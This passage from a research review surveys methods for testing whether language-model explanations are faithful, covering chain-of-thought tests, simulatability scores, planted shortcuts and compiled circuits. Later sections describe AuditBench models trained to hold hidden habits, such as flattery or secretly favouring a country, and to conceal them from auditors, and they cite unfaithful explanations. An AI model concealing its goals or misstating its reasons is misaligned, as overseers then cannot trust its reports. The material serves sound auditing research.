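3. Scale both lists so that the sizes of the contributions are comparable.
4. Take the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional.

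If three input tokens contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is about 0.46. The measure doesn't require designing edits for a particular dataset or judging what counts as a mention. But CC-SHAP could be high for a false explanation, for example if a model used the words "rich man" to choose its answer and used them again to write that wealth played no part.

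Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and eight earlier tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples each. For Llama 2 7B on the sentence-pair task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored at or near 0% on some tests and nearly 100% on others because its answer hardly ever changed. An unchanged answer counts as a pass when the researcher adds a hint but as a failure when the researcher corrupts the reasoning. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found that two more recent metrics disagreed enough to change which explanations were selected as most faithful. Finding out which metric to trust requires measuring diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

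### The chain of thought as a cause of the answer

A chain of thought becomes part of the model's input before the model answers, so it can influence the answer as well as explain it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the chain while keeping the question the same. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tasks.

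One test cuts off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and has the model answer from the part that remains. Researchers plot how often this answer matches the one given after the full chain, against the fraction of the chain kept, and measure the area above the curve. If the answers match 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time after zero to four sentences of a four-sentence chain, the area is about 0.35. A larger area means that the answer depends more on the reasoning.

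In another test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. For instance, one question asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. After the inserted text changed 24% to 20%, it arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Some of the results were:

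| Task | Area when cutting the chain short | Area when adding a mistake | Accuracy without the chain | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain made almost no difference to the science answers, which the model nearly always got right without it. This doesn't show that the chain was false, and Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled could still be faithful. The model's weights and the written reasoning may each be enough to produce the answer, just as a chatbot that learned a dose in training can state it without the leaflet.

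They also replaced the chain with dots, which gave no gain in accuracy, and paraphrased it, which mostly left accuracy unchanged. So for this model the benefit seems to have come from the content of the reasoning, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording. These results are from 2023 and may not hold for models since trained to reason at length.

On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models reason less faithfully. But Siegel and colleagues found that larger models explain more faithfully, and Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with size. The first two findings can both be true, because a more capable model may depend less on its written reasoning and still mention influential words more reliably.

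A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when the answer depends on it. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* describes Turpin and colleagues' experiment as a test of a simple causal picture in which the question leads to the chain and the chain leads to the answer. An unmentioned hint might bypass the chain and affect the answer directly, or it might introduce an error into the chain, such as "3! = 3", which then produces the wrong answer. In the second case, the chain would pass a truncation test because the answer depends on it, even though the chain doesn't mention the hint that caused the error.

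*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) addresses the redundancy between chain and weights by erasing the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights, then checking whether its answer changes. Across four models and four multiple-choice datasets, erasing key steps often changed the answer. The steps that mattered most did not match the ones people found plausible. The result depends on how precisely the method erases a step, because changing the weights can have side effects, as MEMIT's edits did in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments.

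Another test is to give the model a statement that contradicts its explanation. In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hold that this should shift the answer if the explanation is faithful. For example, if a model says that whales are mammals because they feed their young on milk, the researchers add the hint that whales do not feed their young on milk and score the explanation by how much the answer shifts. They then revise the explanation, and the prompt that elicits it, to increase the score, which rose consistently on three datasets.

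In a theoretical analysis, the score is a sound estimator of faithfulness. In practice, though, a false hint also gives the model new evidence. A model that had only memorised that whales are mammals might change its answer when told that whales don't produce milk. The change would show that milk is relevant to the answer, but not that the model had originally used it. Choosing explanations for a high score could make this worse by favouring whichever reason casts the most doubt on the answer when denied.

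### Answers that do not come from a list

Almost all these experiments use multiple-choice questions or a few fixed labels. The exception is Lanham and colleagues' addition problems, which each have a single number as the answer. These formats make it easy to see whether the answer changed. When the output is free text, nearly every edit to the input changes some of the wording, so a literal test would require the explanation to mention every edit. The researcher has to first choose a quantity to measure, then compare any change in it with the variation between repeated runs on the same prompt.

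A longer reply also has many features to explain. Suppose the clinic's chatbot explains its answer with "I followed the clinic's letter". The pharmacist edits the letter and the leaflet separately, generates 50 answers to each version, and records both the dose and the tone. If editing the letter changes only the tone and editing the leaflet changes only the dose, the explanation is right about the tone and wrong about the dose. A single mention rate for the whole reply would hide this. She would need to ask the chatbot about the dose specifically, or work out which part of the reply each stated reason refers to.

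CC-SHAP can already handle longer answers by averaging contributions over their tokens. But, like mean log-probability, that average could miss an explanation that is wrong only about the dose. Matton and colleagues' method looks easier to adapt, by replacing the distribution of multiple-choice answers with the distribution of recommended doses. Evaluators would still have to check the accuracy of the program that extracts doses from the replies and of the model that judges which factors an explanation credits.

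## Tests of whether an explanation helps predict new outputs

Someone who knows why a chatbot gave one answer should be able to guess some of its other answers. If the chatbot recommended tablets because the patient is an adult, it should give different advice for a small child. An explanation's simulatability is how well an observer, either a person or another language model, predicts the model's outputs after reading the explanation.

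*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines forward simulation as an observer predicting the output for the input that the explanation is about. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

An explanation can score well in forward simulation by giving away the answer. For example, anyone who reads "The review is positive because it praises the acting" can predict the word "positive", whatever the classifier relied on. Hase and colleagues described this problem, called leakage, in 2020. They also compared the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation to isolate what the explanation adds.

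### Generality and precision

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoided leakage by testing explanations on new questions. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly there, but GPT-4 gave the opposite answer.

For each explanation, language models wrote several follow-up questions. Observers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers discarded the questions to which it implied none. For the n questions that remained, they calculated:

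precision = (number of questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer) / n

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two of the n questions)

If the BLT explanation implies answers to three questions and GPT-4 gives two of them, precision is 0.67. If the three pairs of questions have similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, generality is 0.70. An explanation needs both precision and generality, because a narrow one can be precise about a few nearly identical questions.

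On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Writing the explanation before the answer made no clear difference. As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01), although the raters agreed with one another to some extent (0.39).

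These figures have no baseline. Random guessing would correctly predict about half of yes/no answers, and an informed reader could do much better without any explanation by assuming that GPT-4 will answer correctly.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help predict its answers, using predictions made without them as a baseline. They turned seven tabular datasets into questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or which group a self-driving car should spare. Each of 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered the questions and explained its answers. Five predictor models then guessed each model's answers to similar questions, once after seeing only the original question and answer, and once after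 seeing the explanation as well. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions. Outside the car dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

The measure is Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so they removed 30% of the errors. An NSG of 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

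Explanations helped predict the outputs of all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest Qwen model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, an NSG of 35.6%. Larger Qwen models did better, but size made no consistent difference among the commercial models.

The averages don't show how much NSG varied by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the car dilemmas.

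NSG also depends on the predictor. The overall accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report imply an NSG of about 0.34 with Qwen3-32B as the predictor and 0.23 with Gemini 3 Flash, which was much better at predicting without the explanations. NSG figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same predictors. All five predictors were language models, so the results may not apply to people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

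Random sampling also limits the score, since no explanation can predict which answer a model will give when its answers vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by running two models repeatedly. A predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so random sampling explains only part of the gap between their scores and 100%.

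All seven tasks have two possible answers, so anyone who works out that the answer will change also knows the new answer. This isn't true of a summary or a poem. Mayne and colleagues also tested three-option questions about social bias, and NSG fell to 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The subject may have contributed more to this drop than the third option, since scores were also low on the car dilemmas.

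They call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. They report rates for ten models, ranging from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The label is a little too strong for some cases, because it includes questions the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

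### How much of the gain is specific to the model

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it has nothing to do with how the model decided. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The results for the top three models in each family were:

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
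|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the other model's explanations still produced 88–95% of the same gain. Most of what NSG measures is therefore not specific to the model being explained.

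Some of the shared gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to assume that a changed question would get a changed answer. When the answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. An explanation could have this effect merely by making the original answer sound secure. Comparing the results with a rule that always predicts the original answer would show how much this effect contributes to the gain.

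The remaining advantage seems to be real. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low pay, junior position, age and education together. When the researchers gave the employee more education and more time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they read that model's own explanation, but not when they read the other model's.

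Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer can't get. Their comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the substitute explanations came from models explaining their own answers, and those models may have used different criteria. An outsider who had studied many of GPT-5.2's answers might have noticed that it gives weight to time at the company.

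### Predicting free text

Nobody could predict the exact wording of a news summary, however good the explanation. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, instead treat an explanation as narrowing the set of outputs a reader should expect. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into atomic units, which are its smallest separate claims. The reader's expectation for a new input x′ is then

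h(x′) = all outputs that contain every unit found in both the explanation and x′

A new input counts as simulatable only if it contains all the explanation's units. For those inputs,

precision = (units of the explanation that appear in the new output) / (all units of the explanation)

Suppose a model explains that its summaries include the main event, a quotation and the number of people affected. If a new article contains all three but its summary leaves out the quotation, the explanation's precision is 2/3. Medical advice needs a further step because a symptom in the question leads to a different item in the answer. GPT-4 Turbo therefore sorts the explanation's units into patient details, which annotators look for in the new question, and suggestions, which they look for in the new answer.

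Student annotators scored GPT-4 Turbo's explanations as follows:

| Task | When the model explained | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The gap between the tasks is large, and it reappeared when GPT-4 Turbo annotated a larger set of outputs from three other models. The effect of explaining before or after answering is less certain, because in the larger set explaining first gave higher precision for news, the opposite of the result with human annotators.

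The medical figures are also less reliable. Annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case, it listed "possible heat-induced asthma", a suspected cause, as a symptom. Only 52 of the 90 new questions it wrote for the medical task were simulatable, compared with 74 of 76 for news.

A new question can include every detail in the explanation plus a new one that changes the right advice. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone with chest pain during exercise who mentions a new high-caffeine supplement. A model that attributes the pain to caffeine would score lower on precision, even if its explanation of its earlier advice was faithful.

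Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations help users predict summaries better, but they report no baseline without the explanation. Most readers already expect a summary to include the main event, so an explanation containing only this point could score 1.00 without adding to what they know. As a check, the researchers generated new outputs with the explanation in the prompt, and precision was 1.00. This suggests that the scoring method can identify outputs that follow an explanation, but not that readers learned anything from it. For a proper baseline, readers would list what they expect before seeing the explanation, and their lists would be scored in the same way.

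Chen and colleagues suggested another approach, in which the observer picks the model's real output from a set that includes fakes. This would give a clear chance level, such as 25% with three fakes. But the result would depend on the fakes, which would have to be good outputs that don't fit the explanation.

### When prediction and faithfulness come apart

An explanation can support good predictions without describing what the model did. From the explanation "This was an easy case", a predictor could infer that small changes probably won't alter the answer, but the explanation gives no reason for the answer. A false reason can also support good predictions if it is correlated with the true one. Mayne and colleagues take their altered cases from real records to avoid unrealistic people, such as an executive on a very low salary. But if seniority and pay always rise together in the records,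 an explanation that cites seniority will predict just as well as one that cites pay. Testing which reason is true requires cases where seniority and pay differ, such as the unrealistic low-paid executive.

Sometimes the predictor barely needs the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. They chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct class would therefore score 0.50. Yet predictors that saw only the task description and class names scored above 0.70 on several datasets, and adding explanations helped little. These predictors must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes.

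Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops predictors from solving the task directly, but it brings leakage back. A dummy explanation that only linked "Class_0" to "surgeon" beat every real method of the kind Poché and colleagues compared it with, although it contained no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. These tests used predictors with up to 15 billion parameters, and larger ones might make better use of explanations.

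Conversely, a faithful explanation may not help if the observer lacks a fact or assumption that the model relies on. In an example from the instructions that Chen and colleagues gave to a language model, a chatbot answers that a bee hummingbird couldn't balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. An observer who knows that a dollar bill weighs about 1 gram will predict "yes". If the chatbot uses a weight of 3 grams instead, it will answer "no", and its explanation will score lower on precision even though the chatbot compared weights both times, as the explanation described.

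Chen and colleagues accept this drawback. They tell observers to follow the explanation wherever it applies, even if it is wrong, and to fill gaps with human knowledge, since finding out what information the model has about every new question would take too long. This is reasonable for measuring how well people will anticipate the model's outputs, but less suitable for measuring faithfulness, because the score then partly reflects whether the model and the observer have the same information.

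Mayne and colleagues cite the hummingbird example as a reason to keep new questions close to the original, so that the predictor needs few facts beyond those in the original. This reduces the problem, but a high NSG then shows only that an explanation helps predict answers to similar questions. NSG fell when they allowed more features to differ.

### Predicting whether a behaviour will change

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) extends prediction tests to open-ended outputs by asking about one behaviour at a time. A predictor reads the original conversation and judges whether a particular edit to it would change how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining some code and misstated the range of numbers that a function could return in 26 of 30 responses. When an automated investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min"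 to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

An edit counts as having an effect if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changes the rate by at most 15. With 30 responses to each prompt, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points, so chance would very rarely produce a 50-point shift. The wording of the responses can vary, as long as a judge can tell whether the behaviour is present.

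In the test's baseline, the predictor sees only the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues compared this with predictors that could also use one of three tools for reading a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models in the main test, or with any of the three predictors. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. The result may not apply to every use of these tools, because the researchers selected behaviours that a change to the prompt could explain.

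They also tested for privileged self-knowledge by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that other model predicted its own. This makes it more likely that an outsider with enough examples could learn whatever gave self-explanations their small advantage in the NSG tests, although predicting behaviour is a different task from writing an explanation.

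Training models to write better explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and those claims were often wrong.

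## Models built so that the right explanation is known

Prediction, removal and mention tests all use the model's outputs to evaluate an explanation, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Researchers can instead choose the mechanism themselves and check whether an explanation method finds it. The chosen mechanism is called a synthetic ground truth. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a simple one when they hid instructions in articles and checked whether ContextCite ranked those instructions first. Other researchers build the mechanism into the model itself, fixing either every step of the computation or only one cause or habit.

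### A whole program in the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) specifies the whole algorithm in advance. It presents a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. The programs use RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to these layers, so the researchers know which part of the network carries out each line.

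One program calculates, at every position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "x a c x" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network does this in two steps:

1. An MLP layer writes 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention layer averages these values up to each position.

A correct explanation has to identify these two layers and what each one does. The compiled network's other two layers do nothing, so a tool that assigns a role to either of them is wrong.

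Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own place. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more natural by compressing their variables into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network also got almost every answer right, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It had apparently learned to store each item's new position as a single number, whereas the compiled network used a separate slot for every possible position. The known explanation therefore no longer matched the network exactly, and checking the network's answers would not have revealed this.

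To get natural weights and keep the key, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train a network to match a chosen circuit, meaning the set of internal components that carries out a task. During training they run the program and the network on one text, but replace an internal value in each with the value it would have had on a second text. Training then reduces

matching loss = Σ L(program's output after the swap, network's output after the swap)

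where L measures how much the two outputs differ. Suppose the first text is "x a c x" and the second is "a a x x". Swapping in the second text's markers for "x", which are 0, 0, 1, 1, changes the program's output to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The network must give the same output when the component that is meant to hold those markers receives the same swap.

An earlier version of this training did not constrain components outside the circuit, and some of them helped compute the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap values in those components and penalise the network if its output changes. They built 86 small models, 85 of them from RASP programs, and evaluated explanation methods on 16 of the 86. In all 16, every swap in the validation data had the intended result.

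They then compared five methods for finding circuits. Each method's score on a task was the area under a curve, which is 1 if the method ranks every true connection above every false one and about 0.5 if it guesses. ACDC, which removes connections and measures the effect, was clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components the task doesn't need. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. It would be higher than a randomly chosen score from edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, 91% of the time. A version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

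These results are hard to apply to generated text. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that Tracr can't represent a probability distribution over the next token, which is what a language model produces. Nearly all the InterpBench models likewise return a label or a number for each token.

### One planted cause

Evaluating attributions only requires knowing which parts of the input matter. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted made-up words in the training data of text classifiers so that the words determined the label. In the simplest version, one word marks a text as positive and another as negative. In a harder version, both words appear and their order determines the label. In a third, a word affects the label only if a particular second word is also present.

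Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that the classifier uses it, so Bastings and colleagues tested classifiers on new texts containing the shortcut. The classifier trained with the shortcut labelled at least 99.7% of them correctly, while one trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. They also tried texts where the planted words contradicted the original label, and the attribution methods did about equally well.

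A correct attribution puts the planted words at the top. For a shortcut of k words,

precision = average over texts of (planted words among the top k) / k

If the top two words include one of the two planted words, precision for that text is 0.5. These were some of the results on short film reviews, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time:

| Attribution method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
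|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Size of gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The size of the gradient measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to small changes in a word's vector. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by that vector. For ordered pairs, the three methods rank on BERT in the reverse of their order on the LSTM. The one-word test on the LSTM would have given little warning, because all three methods scored at least 0.95.

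Small details of a method mattered as much as the choice of method. On BERT, averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking its overall size reduced precision for a single word from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues recommend the size of the gradient for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT, but don't extend this advice to other networks.

Their classifiers output only a label, but the design could also test attributions for generated text. A developer could train a test copy of the clinic's chatbot to halve the dose whenever the leaflet names an invented manufacturer. Repeated runs would show whether the name changes the dose in the trained copy but not in the original. If it does, an attribution method applied to the dose should rank the manufacturer's name first. The known explanation would cover only the dose, so it couldn't be used to grade an explanation of the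 answer's tone.

### Preferences trained in at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, built an answer key for self-explanations. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of one kind, such as two flats or two refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher score:

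score = Σ w × (value of the attribute)

Suppose Macbeth is choosing a flat and gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. Ignoring the other attributes, a flat with values of 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area scores 72 − 32 = 40, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 4 = 36, so he picks the first. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character, without ever including the weights in the training data.

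The models might not have learned the intended weights exactly, so the researchers estimated each model's actual weights from 5,000 new choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. A correct answer matches the estimated weights.

| Model and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
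|---|---|---|
| Reports before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations between the reported weights and the weights the trained models used. The first row shows that the accuracy does not come from common sense, because a model that only guessed what people usually want in a flat would have done no better than the untrained models. For the last row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half the characters and tested it on the other half.

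Unlike a mention test, this design checks how much weight the model says it gives each attribute. However, it only measures whether a model can report these weights when asked about each attribute, not whether it would volunteer them when explaining a choice. The outputs are also choices between two options rather than free text.

### Hidden habits

Other researchers train a model to have a goal or habit and see whether an investigator can find it. In a blind audit, the investigator doesn't know what the goal or habit is. Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit in 2025, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) takes several of its techniques from that work. AuditBench has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country.

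The researchers installed each habit in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the habit, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the habit as something evaluators had observed. Many of the models then revealed the habit when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. One method used only examples of replies that did not reveal the habit. A stronger method, KTO, also trained the models against their earlier replies that had revealed it.

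The investigator is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model and use one additional tool, then it makes ten guesses. It succeeds if a language model judges that any of them describes the habit. Because ten guesses make success easier, its success rate is best compared with that of the same agent when it can only chat, which succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. In this technique, a second model writes varied openings, and the model being tested continues them as plain text, without the usual chat format. Without the second model, the technique did no better than chatting. Tools that examine or alter the network's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. One of these internal tools, which pushes the activity in a direction that researchers associate with honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

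The text-continuation tool succeeded far more often on models trained on documents than on models trained on conversations. On the document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker secrecy training and 82.6% with the stronger. The overall figure of 58.0% implies a success rate of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. One likely reason for the gap is that a model continuing plain text can reproduce something like its training documents, which described the habit outright.

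AuditBench is the closest of these constructions to ordinary chatbot use because its models reply in free text. But its answer key describes a general habit, not the cause of a particular reply. The answer "The model flatters its users" would count as correct even if the investigator couldn't say which compliments came from the habit.

Success depends on the agent as well as the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence in separate tests but didn't help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the tool's output was wrong.

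### Pictures made from known examples

It is too expensive to retrain a large image generator with particular pictures left out. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Wang, Efros and colleagues instead briefly train an existing generator on added pictures, either one photograph of an object or a few pictures in one style. After training on a photograph of a cat, the generator can produce that cat as a watercolour or a tattoo. The researchers know that the photograph influenced these pictures because they added it themselves.

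Wang and colleagues customised more than 18,000 image generators with added photographs and generated over 4 million pictures with them. For each generated picture, a good attribution method should rank the added photograph above random pictures from the generator's original training data. The researchers call this answer key informative but noisy, since the original training data also influenced every picture.

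Their selection of examples may favour methods based on visual resemblance. They removed object categories where the customised generator failed to reproduce the photograph faithfully, which left cases where influence produced a visible likeness. However, a training picture can influence an output without resembling it.

A later paper, *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024), used this test on 400 generated pictures. Its own method did about as well as similarity-based methods on objects and much better on artists' styles. The method from Zheng and colleagues that ignores whether the noise estimate is right came second on styles but did worse on objects. The paper cautions that the test provides little evidence about training sets of millions of pictures. Wang and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by customising generators on 100 to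 1,000 unrelated pictures. They report that the similarity measures they had trained on the small sets still worked, but even 1,000 pictures is far fewer than the billions used to train a commercial generator.

### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

An explanation method that finds a planted mechanism may fail on an ordinary model if the planted one is easier to find. The difference can be large. One InterpBench model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Swapping the activity of a typical component in its circuit changed the answer 99% of the time. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for the same task in GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model, and swapping the activity of a component in that circuit changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average. Some components outside the GPT-2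 small circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

This gap arises partly because each step in the built model takes up a whole layer, while the GPT-2 circuit consists of individual attention heads. But the figures also suggest that GPT-2 distributes the computation across more components, some of which can replace others. A method that looks for a few components with large effects could therefore do well on the built model and poorly on GPT-2.

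Training can also install more than the researchers intended. In the InterpBench models, swapping values outside the circuit had almost no effect, as intended, but setting them to zero sometimes changed the output. On a task that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Both points could be right, since zero may be a value that the component never produces in normal use.

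Plunkett and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that training their models on the choices also taught them, as a side effect, to give the right reports without drawing on whatever produces the choices. The reports would still be accurate for those choices, but they might be less accurate for a preference that a model acquired in some other way.

An exact answer key is still exact at only one level of description. InterpBench's key identifies attention heads but not what happens inside them, and training left each head free to perform its function in more than one way. The weights that Plunkett and colleagues estimated summarise a model's choices but don't describe the computation behind them. Bastings and colleagues know which words matter, but attributions can't express the rule that connects them. An attribution gets full marks for giving both words of an ordered pair a high score,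 even though it doesn't show that their order determines the label.

Gupta and colleagues argue that small built models set a minimum standard, because a method that can't find the circuit in a simple network won't give faithful results on the largest language models. Lindner and colleagues also call their tests a minimum bar, but note that some methods might depend on features that real models have and compiled ones lack. Their caution seems justified, because Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the InterpBench models were very small, possibly because of how the models were trained. This may explain why two methods that rely on gradients did badly, and those methods could do better on an ordinary network. Failure on a built model is strong evidence against a method only if the researcher can rule out the model's construction as the cause.

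Another reply is that built models can be made to resemble ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues measured how accurately networks performed as ACDC discarded more and more components. The results for InterpBench-style models correlated at 0.80 with those for normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr models. But models from the earlier, less strict training scored 0.86, even though their keys were unreliable. Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between 0.80 and 0.86 too small to support any substantial claim. Still, the 0.86 score shows that a network can resemble normally trained ones by this measure without having a correct key.

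Testing methods on several kinds of purpose-built model is a better safeguard, and rankings have often changed from one kind to another. The film-review results reversed between the LSTM and BERT, and Zheng and colleagues' method ranked differently for objects than for styles. ACDC and subnetwork probing had performed about equally in earlier tests, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out in ordinary models. The difference between them on InterpBench might mean that the new test is more sensitive, or that the way its models were built favours ACDC. The earlier tests can't settle this because the circuits they used as answers may be wrong.

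AuditBench provides the most recent evidence. On models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, tools that examine or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that with the stronger secrecy training, tools that had helped on easier models often made the investigator less successful. A laboratory that had tested these tools only on the easiest models would have overestimated them. The result also fits Karvonen and colleagues' prediction tests, in which such tools did not help.

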